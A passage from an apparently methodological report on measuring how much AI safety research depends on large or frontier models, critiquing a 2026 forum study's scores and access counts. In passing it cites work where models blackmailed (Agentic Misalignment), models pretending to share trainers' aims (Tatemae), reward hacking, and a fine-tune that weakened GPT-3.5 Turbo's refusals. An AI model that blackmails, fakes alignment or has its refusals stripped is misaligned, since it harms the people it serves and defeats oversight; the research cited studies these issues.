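Some publications will have no readable text. If only 620 of the 744 safety papers from 2025 are readable, each of those 620 can receive a weight of 744/620 = 1.2. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) uses weights of this kind. The weighting works if the missing papers resemble the available ones from the same stratum. It would fail if, for example, the missing papers were mostly company reports on closed models.

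Unequal weights also reduce precision. The *Kish effective sample size* shows by how much:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If 100 papers have a weight of 1 and another 100 have a weight of 5, the sample is only about as informative as 138 equally weighted papers. Very large weights can make a result depend on a handful of papers. Trišović and colleagues left a field out of their main tables if each of its 2024 papers in their sample represented 15 or more papers.

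An "unclear" label is harder to handle, because unclear papers may differ from the rest in how much they relied on large pretrained models. A paper that is vague about its models may be more likely to have used one only in passing. Best-case and worst-case bounds avoid guessing. Suppose that, of 1,000 papers, 800 used a large pretrained model, 120 didn't and 80 are unclear. Counting every unclear paper as a non-user gives 80%, and counting every one as a user gives 88%. Dropping them gives 87%, which is near the top of the range, and reporting only that figure would hide that the true one could be as low as 80%.

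The bounds are much wider relative to the estimate when a category is rare. The forum study dropped 44 unclear contributions and found that 2.7% of the rest needed frontier capability. Including the unclear ones gives a range of 2.5% to 10.9%. The upper end is very unlikely, since all 44 would have to have needed a frontier model, but the labels alone don't rule out 4% or 5%.

These bounds account only for missing information. To include sampling error, the team can calculate an interval for each bound, then report the lower end of the lower bound's interval and the upper end of the upper bound's interval. If the resulting range is too wide to be useful, rereading the unclear papers or writing to their authors will usually narrow it more than enlarging the sample.

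### Reporting checklist

A published share should come with enough detail for a reader to recalculate it:

- **The quantity:** use share or need share, for which kind of model, with the size threshold and the definition of "frontier".
- **The corpus:** the number of publications in each year and subfield group, and the number that people read.
- **The raw share and the corrected share**, with the name of the correction.
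- **The classifier:** its exact version and instructions, whether it labelled sentences or whole publications, and its sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each period, with intervals.
- **The hand labels:** how the team chose the publications, how many it labelled, and whether anyone used them to tune the classifier.
- **The coders:** raw agreement and kappa before discussion, separately for use and need.
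- **The yearly shares** next to the pooled one, with the weights.
- **The interval**, and whether it covers uncertainty about the classifier's error rates as well as sampling.
- **Missing and unclear publications:** how many there were, how the team weighted them, and the best-case and worst-case bounds.
- **The labels themselves**, one row for each model in each publication.

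## The 2026 count of 521 safety publications

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* is the closest existing measurement of how much empirical alignment research has relied on large pretrained models. It was posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers read, and aimed to test whether good safety research depends on the most capable models. The study covers 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, with citation counts from 18 August 2026. A language model judged how strongly each one's central result depended on frontier capability.

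### How the study scored each publication

The 521 contributions come from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety*. The author gave GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the text of each contribution, its publication date, the models it used and information about the most capable LLM at the time. GPT-5.6-sol assigned each contribution a capability-dependence score from 1 to 4, or labeled it "unclear" if there was too little evidence. It scored 477 and labeled 44 unclear.

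| Score | Meaning | Example and reason | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result did not depend on experiments with AI models | *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*: definitions, proofs and small computed examples | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older, specialised or other non-frontier models were enough | *Latent Adversarial Training*: the defence worked on two task-specific models and Llama-2-7B-chat, which was far below the frontier | 248 | 52.0% |
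| 3 | Stronger models clearly improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the central result | *Agentic Misalignment*: o3 and Claude Opus 4 made the finding more relevant, but DeepSeek-R1 also blackmailed | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | The central result needed frontier capability, behaviour or access | *Deliberative Alignment*: OpenAI trained its own o1 before release, and no weaker model in the paper showed the result | 13 | 2.7% |

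Under the rubric, a 4 requires both the use of a frontier model and evidence that the model was necessary, not just helpful. The second requirement is hard to apply when researchers tested no weaker model, as in *Deliberative Alignment*.

A score of 4 can also mean that an experiment needs a very capable model or that it needs access only the developer has, such as the ability to retrain a closed model before release. If some of the 13 items needed only the access, fewer than 2.7% needed a very capable model.

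"Non-frontier" is relative to the date, so a low score doesn't mean a small or cheap model would have been enough. DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker models in *Agentic Misalignment*, has 671 billion parameters.

### Frontier need is higher in cited work and company research

The author divided each paper's citations by its age in years and called the top quarter highly cited. The cutoff was 45.8 citations a year, so a two-year-old paper needed about 92. Of the 96 highly cited papers with a score, 44.8% scored 1 or 2, 47.9% scored 3 and 7.3% scored 4. Their median score was 3, compared with 2 for the whole dataset.

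The study compares the 96 highly cited papers with a total that includes them, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. Subtracting them leaves 381 items, of which 69.3% scored 1 or 2, 29.1% scored 3 and 1.6% scored 4. Seven of the 13 frontier-dependent items are therefore among the highly cited papers, and six are among the other 381. Those 381 include items with no citation data, because only 409 of the 521 contributions could be matched to a citation count. Reports and forum posts are especially likely to be missing from citation indexes.

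Publications with at least one author from a frontier laboratory also scored higher:

| | Frontier laboratory involved | Other known affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–2 | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| Score 3 | 46.6% | 28.2% |
| Score 4 | 6.1% (9 items) | 1.1% (3 items) |
| Mean score | 2.53 | 2.19 |
| Median score | 3 | 2 |

The rubric accounts for part of the difference at score 4 because it counts a need for frontier access. Only a laboratory's staff and partners can experiment on its unreleased models, so such work will nearly always have a laboratory author. The difference at score 3 is larger and harder to explain this way.

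The citation and laboratory results also overlap. Frontier laboratories were involved in 36.3% of the 465 publications with known affiliations but in 52.0% of the 98 highly cited ones, so about 30% of laboratory publications were highly cited, compared with 16% of the rest. Frontier models may lead to more important findings, but a famous laboratory's papers may also attract citations whatever models they use. The study can't separate these explanations, and it states that none of its results show cause and effect.

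### The subfields differ more than the laboratories do

The subfield of evaluations and benchmarks, which measures what models can do and tend to do, is the only one with a median score of 3. Stronger models helped in 62.5% of its items. This is unsurprising, because a test of how well AI agents carry out long tasks is more informative if some of the agents can finish them.

Interpretability is at 2, and 90 of its 104 items (86.5%) scored 1 or 2. Researchers who want to explain how networks store facts can often start with a small one. All 43 items in theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.10, so roughly 39 of them scored 1. About 20 of the 59 items that scored 1 therefore belong to other subfields.

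Control and monitoring has the highest proportion of frontier-dependent items, at 8.9%. The author notes that a model too weak to get around any safeguard is a poor test of safeguards. But the dataset has only 13 frontier-dependent items, so the 8.9% must come from a few publications. If the figure is 4 out of 45, for example, a 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%, which is too wide to show that control needs frontier models more often than other subfields do.

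Because of these differences, the overall distribution depends on the mix of subfields. Adding 50 evaluation papers with the same score distribution as the existing ones would raise the score-3 share of the whole dataset from 32.9% to 35.7%, without any change in how researchers work.

### The change after 2022 rests on about 25 items

Of the scored items from 2019 to 2022, 88.0% scored 1 or 2. That share fell to 61.3% in 2023 and stayed between 61.3% and 64.8% through 2025. The author suggests that it fell because capable chat models arrived and gave researchers something new to experiment on. The timing fits, since most outside researchers had no cheap, scriptable chatbot before March 2023.

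The early group, 2019 to 2022, contains only 25 scored items, 22 of them at scores 1 or 2. These counts are inferred from the yearly percentages and are the only ones consistent with 477 items in total and 268 in 2025. With so few early items, the drop of 27 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 44 points.

Those 25 items were also selected in an unusual way. The earliest review in the dataset dates from 2023, so a paper from 2020 could get in only if the editors still thought it worth listing three years later. Definitions and proofs probably stay relevant longer than experiments on models that nobody uses any more. If so, the 88.0% overstates the share of work from those years that could have been done without stronger models.

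The share of frontier-dependent items fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. These percentages also rest on small counts. The 2025 figure is five items out of 268, and the 2023 figure must be either four out of 62 or six out of 93. If the classifier had wrongly labeled two of the 2023 items as frontier-dependent, much of the decline would disappear. The author's weaker claim, that frontier dependence shows no sign of rising, is much safer.

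The author also concludes from the stable scores that safety research needs about the same minimum level of capability as it did in 2023, but this doesn't follow because the scores are relative to a moving frontier. Suppose GPT-4 was the strongest model when a 2023 experiment worked on GPT-3.5, and o3 was among the strongest when a 2025 experiment worked on GPT-4o but not on GPT-3.5. Both would score 2 or 3, although the later experiment needed a much better model. The scores would look just as stable if the minimum had risen every year but stayed below the frontier.

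### What the scores imply for the use share

The scores measure only the need for frontier models, but they put loose limits on how many publications used any large pretrained model.

At most 418 of the 477 scored items (87.6%) rested on a model, since the other 59 scored 1, meaning they rested on no model. This upper limit covers only models that supported the central result. A paper that proves a theorem could score 1 even if a researcher used a chatbot to check the algebra.

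Most of the 59 items don't belong in a count of empirical work. Removing them leaves 418 items, of which 59.3% scored 2, 37.6% scored 3 and 3.1% scored 4. The share that needed a frontier model rises only from 2.7% to 3.1%, and the share that at least benefited from stronger models from 35.6% to 40.7%.

This only approximates the empirical part of the dataset. An experiment that tests a method of supervising AI by having two people debate in front of a human judge would be empirical but could score 1. A mainly theoretical paper with a small demonstration could score 2.

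Score 2 makes the use share impossible to read off. It covers the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which qualifies as a large pretrained model, but also image classifiers, small game-playing agents and tiny transformers trained on arithmetic, which don't. Items with a score of 3 or 4 almost certainly used a large pretrained model, since these scores require a contribution from more capable models. The use share among the 418 items then depends on what fraction of the 248 score-2 items used one:

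| Score-2 items that used a large pretrained model | Use share among the 418 |
|---|---|
| None | 40.7% |
| Half | 70.3% |
| 80% | 88.1% |
| All | 100% |

The true value is very unlikely to be near the bottom, because open-weight models with several billion parameters have been standard in research since 2023 and most of the dataset is newer than that. But the scores alone aren't enough to tell 70% from 95%.

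Finding the use share wouldn't take much work. The classifier also recorded which models each publication used, for a comparison of open and closed models, so anyone with the dataset could look up the models' sizes and apply a threshold. Another way would be to read a random 100 of the 248 score-2 items. If 80 of them used a large pretrained model, the estimated use share would be 88%, give or take about 4 points.

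The scores also don't show how many publications *needed* a large pretrained model. Some publications with a score of 3, such as *Agentic Misalignment*, would have been impossible without an LLM, while others may have used one for something a person could have done. The only firm lower limit on this share is the 3.1% that needed a frontier model.

### Ten hand labels

The author labelled ten randomly chosen publications by hand and compared the scores with the classifier's. The scores matched for five publications. For the other five, one score was 2 and the other was 3, and the classifier gave the higher score in four. The classifier's mean score was 2.30, compared with the author's 2.00.

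The disagreements arose because the classifier and the author applied the rubric differently. The classifier gave a 3 if a larger model graded answers more like a person would or generated better training data, counting either as a clear improvement. The author gave a 2 whenever a non-frontier model had already established the central claim. Both readings are defensible, but they measure different things. The published 32.9% follows the classifier's reading, so the author thinks it is more likely too high than too low.

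Ten labels are too few to show how much the classifier overstates the share of items at scores 3 and 4. It puts that share at 35.6%, and its average excess in this sample is 30 points. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that excess, giving 5.6% with a margin of error of roughly 42 points. The labels are therefore compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to nearly half.

These ten may not be a fully independent test either. The author labelled only ten publications by hand and also used manual labels to calibrate the classifier, so some of the ten may have been used for both calibration and testing. If so, agreement on new publications could be even lower.

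Confusion between scores 2 and 3 matters less for the share of papers that used large models. A paper that benefited from a larger grading model used a large model whichever score is correct, so the table's 40.7% is still a reasonable lower limit.

Neither the author nor the classifier gave any of the ten publications a 4. At a rate of 2.7%, only about a quarter of samples this size would contain one. The comparison therefore gives almost no information about the study's best-known number.

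### Three versions of the instructions

The author also had the classifier score the same random sample of 100 publications with three versions of the rubric. One was the default, one made it easier to give a 3 or 4, and one made it harder.

| Rubric | Scored | Scores 1–2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 91 | 59 | 32 | 0 | 2.21 |
| Easier to score high | 98 | 53 | 40 | 5 | 2.38 |
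| Harder to score high | 95 | 65 | 30 | 0 | 2.18 |

The median score was 2 every time, so the finding that most items didn't need a frontier model doesn't depend on the exact wording. However, the number of publications that scored 3 varied with the wording, from 30 to 40. This test can't show which version is right, because the same model scored the publications each time and could repeat the same mistake.

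The default rubric produced no 4s, although the full dataset has 13. A random sample of 100 of the 521 contributions should contain two or three of them, and has about a 6% chance of containing none. The absence may be due to chance, or the classifier may have given some publications a 4 in the main run but a lower score, or "unclear", in this one. Running the default rubric several times on the 13 items would show which explanation is right.

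With the more generous rubric, five of the same 100 publications scored 4, which raised the frontier-dependent share from 0% to 5%. That difference is larger than the 2.7% being measured. But 5% is still rare, even though this rubric was written to favour the opposite conclusion.

### How uncertain the 2.7% is

For a rare category, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the usual margin of error, which can run below zero. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of items and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

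[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 13 out of 477, *p* is 0.0273 and *z*²/*n* is 0.0081. The centre of the interval is (0.0273 + 0.0040) / 1.0081, or 3.1%, and the margin is 1.5 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from 1.6% to 4.6%. Removing the score-1 items leaves 13 out of 418, and the interval becomes 1.8% to 5.2%.

This interval covers only sampling error. It shows how much the percentage might vary if someone drew another 477 publications at random from the same large pool and the classifier labelled every one correctly. It would be just as narrow if the classifier had guessed, because it doesn't account for labelling errors.

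Modest labelling errors could make the estimate wrong by about as much as the interval allows for, or more. If the classifier finds 95% of frontier-dependent items but wrongly scores 1% of the others as 4, correcting for sensitivity and specificity lowers the estimate from 2.7% to 1.8%. If it never wrongly scores an item as 4 but finds only half of the true cases, the estimate rises to 5.5%, which is outside the interval. Nobody has measured either error rate for this study. The 44 unclear items add to the uncertainty.

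A short check would remove much of this doubt. Someone could read all 13 items that scored 4, to see whether that score is right, and a random 100 of the 157 that scored 3, where missed cases are most likely. If none of the 100 needed a frontier model, there would very probably be no more than two such cases among all 157. Including the 44 unclear items, the check would require reading 157 publications in total.

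### The editors chose the publications

Other people's choices also shaped the pool that the items came from. Arb Research describes its 2025 review as shallow because the editors aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. But their search was broad, covering every alignment paper on arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment research) and a year of Twitter posts.

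Many of the same people worked on more than one edition. McAleese, who co-wrote the last two, lists five authors for the 2024 review and nine for the 2025 review, with four in common. If this group tends to notice certain kinds of work, the dataset probably over-represents that work in both years, so agreement between the two years is only weak evidence against such a bias.

The reviews also organise research by agenda, which affects the mix of subfields. In Arb Research's online version of the 2025 edition, the evaluation section includes 34 papers on testing for particular capabilities, 13 on autonomy, 11 on whether models understand their own situation, 6 on weapons of mass destruction and 5 on progress towards human-level AI. Stronger models are often more interesting to test on these subjects. A review that gave the same space to fairness or the robustness of image classifiers would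 have produced lower scores.

The dataset includes only some of the items listed in the reviews, which were already selective. The 2025 edition alone has about 800 links, while the dataset has 521 items from three editions, though many of the links presumably lead to things other than publications.

More than half of the scored items (268, or 56%) date from 2025, so the overall percentages mostly describe that year. Frontier dependence was somewhat more common before 2025, at 8 of 209 items (3.8%). The dataset contains nothing from 2026, so it omits the studies in which Claude agents carried out alignment research. It also omits unpublished work inside the laboratories, where the author expects frontier dependence to be most common.

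### Which findings survive

| Finding | Verdict | Deciding consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Few published results needed a frontier model | Survives | Even the rubric written to find more of them found 5% |
| The figure is 2.7% | Only as "a few per cent" | Nobody has checked the 13 items or looked for missed ones |
| Stronger models helped in about a third of cases | Uncertain, probably too high | The author's own reading of the rubric gives fewer |
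| Evaluations benefit more from stronger models than interpretability does | Survives in direction | At least 86.5% of interpretability items scored 1–2, against at most 37.5% of evaluation items |
| Highly cited and laboratory work scores higher | Probably survives | The gaps are large, but their causes are unclear |
| Dependence on stronger models rose after 2022 | Probably survives, size unknown | Only about 25 early items, chosen in hindsight |
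| Frontier need has fallen since 2023 | Too weak to rely on | Four or six items in 2023 and five in 2025 |
| The minimum capability that research needs has stayed the same | Does not survive | The scores are relative to a frontier that kept moving |

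## Counts by type of access and model size

The 2026 forum study recorded which models each publication used. This record is a closer measure of the use share than the study's capability-dependence scores. Several other counts cover access or model size, but most are of science in general.

### Most safety publications combine open and closed models

The study's author sorted 330 publications by the kinds of model they used. The numbers of publications in this table follow from the published percentages:

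| Models used | Publications | Share of all 330 | Share of 93 highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed | 212 | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| Open only | 85 | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| Closed only, through an API | 27 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Closed only, inside the developer | 6 | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Most publications used both open and closed models, so far more used each kind than the "only" rows show. In total, 297 of the 330 publications (90%) used an open model and 245 (74%) used a closed one.

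Among the highly cited papers, 85% used an open model and 87% a closed one. Counting papers in the mixed row, which used both, closed models are 13 percentage points more common among the highly cited papers, and open models 5 points less common. The author concludes that influential work is distinguished by breadth of access rather than by use of closed models, because papers that used only closed models are hardly more common in this group. That comparison leaves out the closed models used by papers in the mixed row. A paper that tests ten models may also attract citations simply because people want to see the comparison.

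It isn't clear which publications the 330 represent. Together with the 51 that the author excluded for using no model or an unknown one, they make up 381 of the 521 in the dataset, leaving 140 unexplained. The number of scored items outside the highly cited group is also 381, which may be a coincidence. If the 330 do exclude the highly cited papers, combining the two columns gives 89% for open models and 77% for closed ones, so the main result would hardly change.

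Nearly every closed general-purpose model is large, so the about 245 publications that used closed models must have used a large pretrained model. They make up 53% of the 462 publications in the dataset, leaving out the 59 items that rested on no model. This is a better lower limit on the use share than the 41% from the scores alone. The 90% for open models can't be used this way, because open models also include small ones such as ResNet-50 and the smallest GPT-2.

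### Sixty-six safety papers from before ChatGPT's effects

An earlier count looked only at safety research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, wanted to know what access outside researchers need to study closed models safely. They divided access to a language model into five categories:

- Sampling means sending the model prompts and collecting its output, sometimes with the probability it gave to each possible next word.
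- Fine-tuning can use labelled examples or rewards.
- Inspecting means reading its parameters or its activations, the values it computes for a particular input.
- Modifying means changing those values as the model runs, for instance by setting part of the network to zero to see which behaviour disappears.
- "Meta" access covers information and materials around the model, such as its training data, copies saved during training, and related models of other sizes.

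In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected the safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020. They removed irrelevant ones by hand, which left 30, and then added 36 papers that cited these and passed the same filter.

| Research area | Model built in-house | API | Open-source | Several routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
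| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 (48%) | 6 (9%) | 22 (33%) | 6 (9%) | 66 |

A third of the evaluation papers relied on an API alone, but none of the alignment or interpretability papers did. Almost all the papers sampled from a model, which can be done through an API. But almost three quarters of the alignment papers also fine-tuned a model, and interpretability papers were the most likely to inspect or modify a model's internals. In August 2023, OpenAI's API allowed fine-tuning only of basic GPT-3 models, Google's API didn't allow fine-tuning, and no API from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google let customers see or change activations, so researchers who needed more access than this had to work for a developer, build a model or download one.

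In-house models are the largest group, partly because the search started from five organisations that build or study models. Of the 37 industry papers, 26 used a model that the researchers or their employer had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used open-source models, five used an API and two used more than one type of access. Some in-house models were small, including toy networks that researchers trained for a single interpretability experiment.

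The 66 papers can't be used to estimate what share of empirical alignment research relied on large pretrained models, because Bucknall and Trager excluded papers mainly about reinforcement-learning systems and papers that gave too little information about their models. These exclusions removed many of the papers least likely to count as using large pretrained models.

Only 9% of these papers combined several kinds of access, compared with 64% that used both open and closed models in the forum study. The definitions and samples differ, but much of the gap probably reflects a real change, because the literature search ended only weeks after the early 2023 releases that gave outside researchers more capable models to compare.

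### What researchers can tell an interviewer

Publications record only research that people finished. To learn about the rest, Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve AI researchers. Six worked at universities, four worked at AI companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at a company. Seven of the eight academics said that access to models could determine whether they pursued a project.

One researcher described "entire projects that we might have done" at an academic laboratory, which chose other topics instead. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but could not do so without a practical way to fine-tune one. A third wanted to explain how models keep track of what a symbol such as *x* stands for. GPT-4 did this easily, but the downloadable models that the researcher could examine did it poorly, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism in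 them. These accounts cover what researchers needed as well as what they used, and counting publications could not have revealed them.

Access to a newer model could also revive a project. One team tried to improve language models with feedback written by other language models, but got mediocre results with an early OpenAI model. The team reconsidered the idea when ChatGPT's model became available through the API. If the team later published, readers would see that the paper used ChatGPT, but probably not that the same idea had worked poorly with an older model.

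Bucknall and Trager chose interviewees to cover a range of seniority, subjects and employers, so seven out of twelve is not a reliable estimate of the share across the field. The answers can also be biased. Academics who want more access have a reason to stress how much the lack of it limits their work, and the wording of a question can steer the answer. In one exchange, the interviewer asked whether the researcher found the available access "restricting", and the researcher agreed emphatically.

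A survey can reach more people, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of alignment researchers use large pretrained models, and that 40% of users but only 20% of non-users reply to a survey. Users would then make up 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.04), or 89%, of the replies. Surveys also tend to count uses that had little effect on a result. Trišović and colleagues note that surveys of scientists find high rates of language-model use without showing how central the models were to the work. A paper is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to interpret and replicate its results, so a model that appears in the methods probably affected the results.

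No later survey of alignment researchers seems to have asked systematically which models they use or which projects they gave up. A useful survey would draw a random sample from the corpus and ask each author about one named paper. It would ask which models they ran, what they used them for, and which model they would have preferred but couldn't get. The compiler would already know which models the papers mention, so comparing respondents' papers with nonrespondents' papers would reveal much of the response bias.

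### Uses that require a model's weights

Three CSET researchers made a more detailed study of what people do with models. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined papers from 2019 to 2024 in any field. They found 258 that used open models in ways that required the weights, and 137 that used closed models. Both totals include a few duplicates. From these papers they identified eight kinds of use:

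| Use | What researchers do | Requires weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or subject | Usually | 67% |
| Examination | Analyse parameters and internal processes | Usually | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink a model so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Alter a model in other ways, for example to change its behaviour | Yes | 16% |
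| Continued pretraining | Extend general knowledge with much more text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merge models or join a language model to an image model | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how models run on particular chips | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the outputs | No | Not counted |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. Prompting was almost the only use of closed models. Miller and colleagues found 129 papers by searching for GPT-4 and Claude 3, and all of them involved prompting. They needed a separate search to find eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, and all eight used models from the GPT-3 family.

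Closed fine-tuning services were quite restrictive. In June 2025, OpenAI's service limited training data to 512 megabytes unless a customer requested more, down from twice that earlier in the CSET project. Users could adjust a few settings and track three measures of progress, but they couldn't see what had changed inside the model.

Some of the papers are safety research. In one, researchers in Singapore located the layers of Llama-2 and Mistral models that mattered most for safety and edited them to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. This required access to the weights. In another, a team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API on a handful of harmful examples, which made it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. API access was enough because the team needed little data and only had to observe the model's answers.

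Open weights account for 258 of the total of 395, or 65%, but this share mostly reflects how many papers Miller and colleagues reviewed for each type of access, not how much language model research relies on open weights. They searched for eight families of open models and reviewed 557 papers, but for only two closed families, plus the GPT-3 papers, and reviewed 203. They stopped there because more closed-model papers seemed unlikely to reveal new uses, which is sensible for compiling a list of uses but not for estimating how common they are.

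The search also found only papers that named a model in the title or abstract, and it took at most the 100 most cited for each model family. Papers on open models were dropped if they only prompted the model. The sample could therefore include a safety paper that only asked GPT-4 about its values, but would exclude the same study of Llama-2. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can't represent all research on either kind of model.

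### Open-weight models across science

Dunivin's search of scientific papers gives a better idea of how common open-weight models are. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the 16,125 papers that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one. Of the 29,000 papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. Across both groups, 32,388 of 45,125 papers (72%) used open-weight models.

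The forum study's 90% is close to the figure for papers with several model families, which makes sense because safety research often compares models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the forum study covers earlier years and counts open models of any type, not just generative language models.

Papers that use a single model family are better evidence of what researchers prefer, since adding one more open model to a comparison takes little effort. Among these papers, the share using GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while the share using Alibaba's Qwen reached 22.0% and Meta's Llama 8.6%. Chinese developers made about 60% of the open-weight models used in these papers. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, after adjustment for date and field. The open-weight share in an alignment corpus could therefore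 depend on which countries its authors work in.

Dunivin also reports a lower open-weight share for 2026, 35.8%, among single-family papers whose authors' countries are known. Missing country data can distort this share. Over the whole period, country data were available for 65.9% of open-weight papers but 82.1% of closed-model papers, and those rates alone would reduce a true share of 44% to about 39%.

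Open models also dominated before 2025. Trišović and colleagues found that 78% of the foundation models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. Scientists customised the model in 40% of open-model adoptions and 18% of closed-model adoptions. But from 2020 to 2023, use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open ones. Much of that growth came from language models with over 100 billion parameters.

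### Model size and age

Nobody has published the distribution of model sizes in alignment research as a whole. The closest evidence covers interpretability, the largest subfield in the conference tracker. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which presents tools for experimenting on the internals of very large open models, uses 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

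A model with a low score isn't necessarily small by the 1-billion-parameter standard. Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored about 35%, so some of these papers would still count towards the use share for large models, though almost certainly not towards the frontier share. Hardware is one reason for the lag. *NNsight and NDIF* describes models of up to 70 billion parameters as manageable for laboratories with top-end chips, and anything larger as far more difficult. Most of the open models in Miller and colleagues' sample had 7 to 70 billion parameters, though that partly reflects which model families they selected.

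Scientists in other fields use even smaller models. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and about two fifths had fewer than 100 million. The average new model that year was 6.9 times the size of the average adopted model, whereas in 2015 the average adopted model was 5.4 times the size of the average new one. On average, models were 3.3 years old when the papers using them were published in linguistics and chemistry, and 6.0 years old in physics.

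These figures probably understate the size of the models used in alignment research. Alignment papers since 2023 mostly concern language models, which accounted for only 25% of all adoptions, while vision models, which are often small, accounted for 62%. By the end of 2024, however, scientists in all fields had adopted models of over 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times. If a few hundred of those adoptions were in alignment research, they would be a tiny part of science but a large part of the alignment field's output up to then.

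After adjustment for year and field, papers that used models with ten times as many parameters had about 1.2 times as many citations. The highly cited papers in the forum study fit the same pattern. Neither study can show whether using larger models made the research better.

### Experiments that nobody can rerun

When a company withdraws a closed model from its API, outsiders can no longer repeat the experiments that used it. Wolfrath and colleagues measured how soon this happens in biomedicine. Commercial closed models accounted for 77.7% of the 8,931 uses of specific models or products in the papers they studied, and open-weight models, which people can keep indefinitely, accounted for 12.2%. In 41.6% of all uses, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared (256 uses) or was due to retire it within two years.

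The two-year window understates the problem, because it excludes a paper from early 2023 if the model it used lasted until late 2026. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 for retirement on 23 October 2026. These four models account for 3,920 of the uses, or 44%.

The experiment that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals shows how this affects safety research. The same team also ran it on Llama-2. If OpenAI kept to its schedule, outsiders can still repeat the experiment on Llama-2 but not on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the stronger, commercial model. Alignment research is probably less exposed to this problem than biomedicine, since only 10% of the forum study's 330 publications relied on closed models alone, and the rest used at least one model that people can keep.

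A model can also change while its name stays the same. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described complaints about models changing halfway through an analysis without notice. *Tatemae* (2026), a study of whether models pretend to share their trainers' aims, describes exact reproduction with closed API models as "best-effort", partly because of silent version changes. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that operate computers, researchers ran Llama and Qwen on their own machines but reached GPT, Gemini and Claude through intermediary services, and couldn't verify which exact versions those services supplied.

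Retiring a closed model doesn't change the use share, because the paper still records what its authors ran. But it makes the need share harder to check, since nobody can then run the original model and a smaller one under the same conditions. Anyone compiling these counts should therefore record each closed model's release and retirement dates.

### The counts side by side

| Count | Safety research? | Population | Unit | Years | Result |
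|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 forum study | Yes | 330 publications from annual safety reviews, with known models | Publication | 2019–2025 | 90% used an open model, 74% a closed one |
| Bucknall and Trager | Yes | 66 papers from five organisations and papers citing them | Publication | 2020 to April 2023 | 48% in-house, 33% open-source, 9% API, 9% several routes |
| *NNsight and NDIF* | Partly | Interpretability papers from one survey | Publication | From February 2023 | 60.6% studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU |
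| Miller and colleagues | No | Well-cited papers naming selected models | Publication | 2019–2024 | 258 needed weights and 137 used closed models; no field-wide share |
| Dunivin | No | Papers in all fields that used a language model | Publication | January to June 2026 | 72% used an open-weight family |
| Trišović and colleagues | No | Papers in all fields that used a foundation model | Use of a model by a paper | 2019–2024 for openness, 2024 for size | 78% open; nearly three quarters under 1 billion parameters |
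| Wolfrath and colleagues | No | Biomedical papers naming a specific model in the abstract | Use of a model by a paper | 2022 to March 2026 | 77.7% commercial closed models; 41.6% retired at publication or due to retire within two years |

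## Testing whether smaller or older models would have sufficed

The counts so far show which models researchers ran, but not whether weaker models would have been enough. Finding out requires comparing the actual research with an imagined case in which the researchers had only weaker models.

### What to hold fixed and what to take away

Anyone running the comparison has to decide which result must still hold, which models the researchers can't use, and how much they can change their experiment.

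The result is the one-sentence central claim from the decision procedure, and its wording must not change once the reruns begin.

The ban covers every model above some level of capability. It could apply only to the model under study, or also to models that graded answers, wrote training data or helped to train the smaller model. This choice matters because of *distillation*, which is training a small model on a larger one's output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that Qwen3-8B got its reasoning skills by distillation from a model with 235 billion parameters. A small model from 2025 is therefore a poor stand-in for what researchers could have used if large models had never existed.

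A strict test of whether a weaker model would have sufficed requires researchers to repeat the same experiment with that model. A looser test lets them change the prompts, the training data or the whole design, as long as they establish the same claim. Loosening the test can lower the capability required but cannot raise it.

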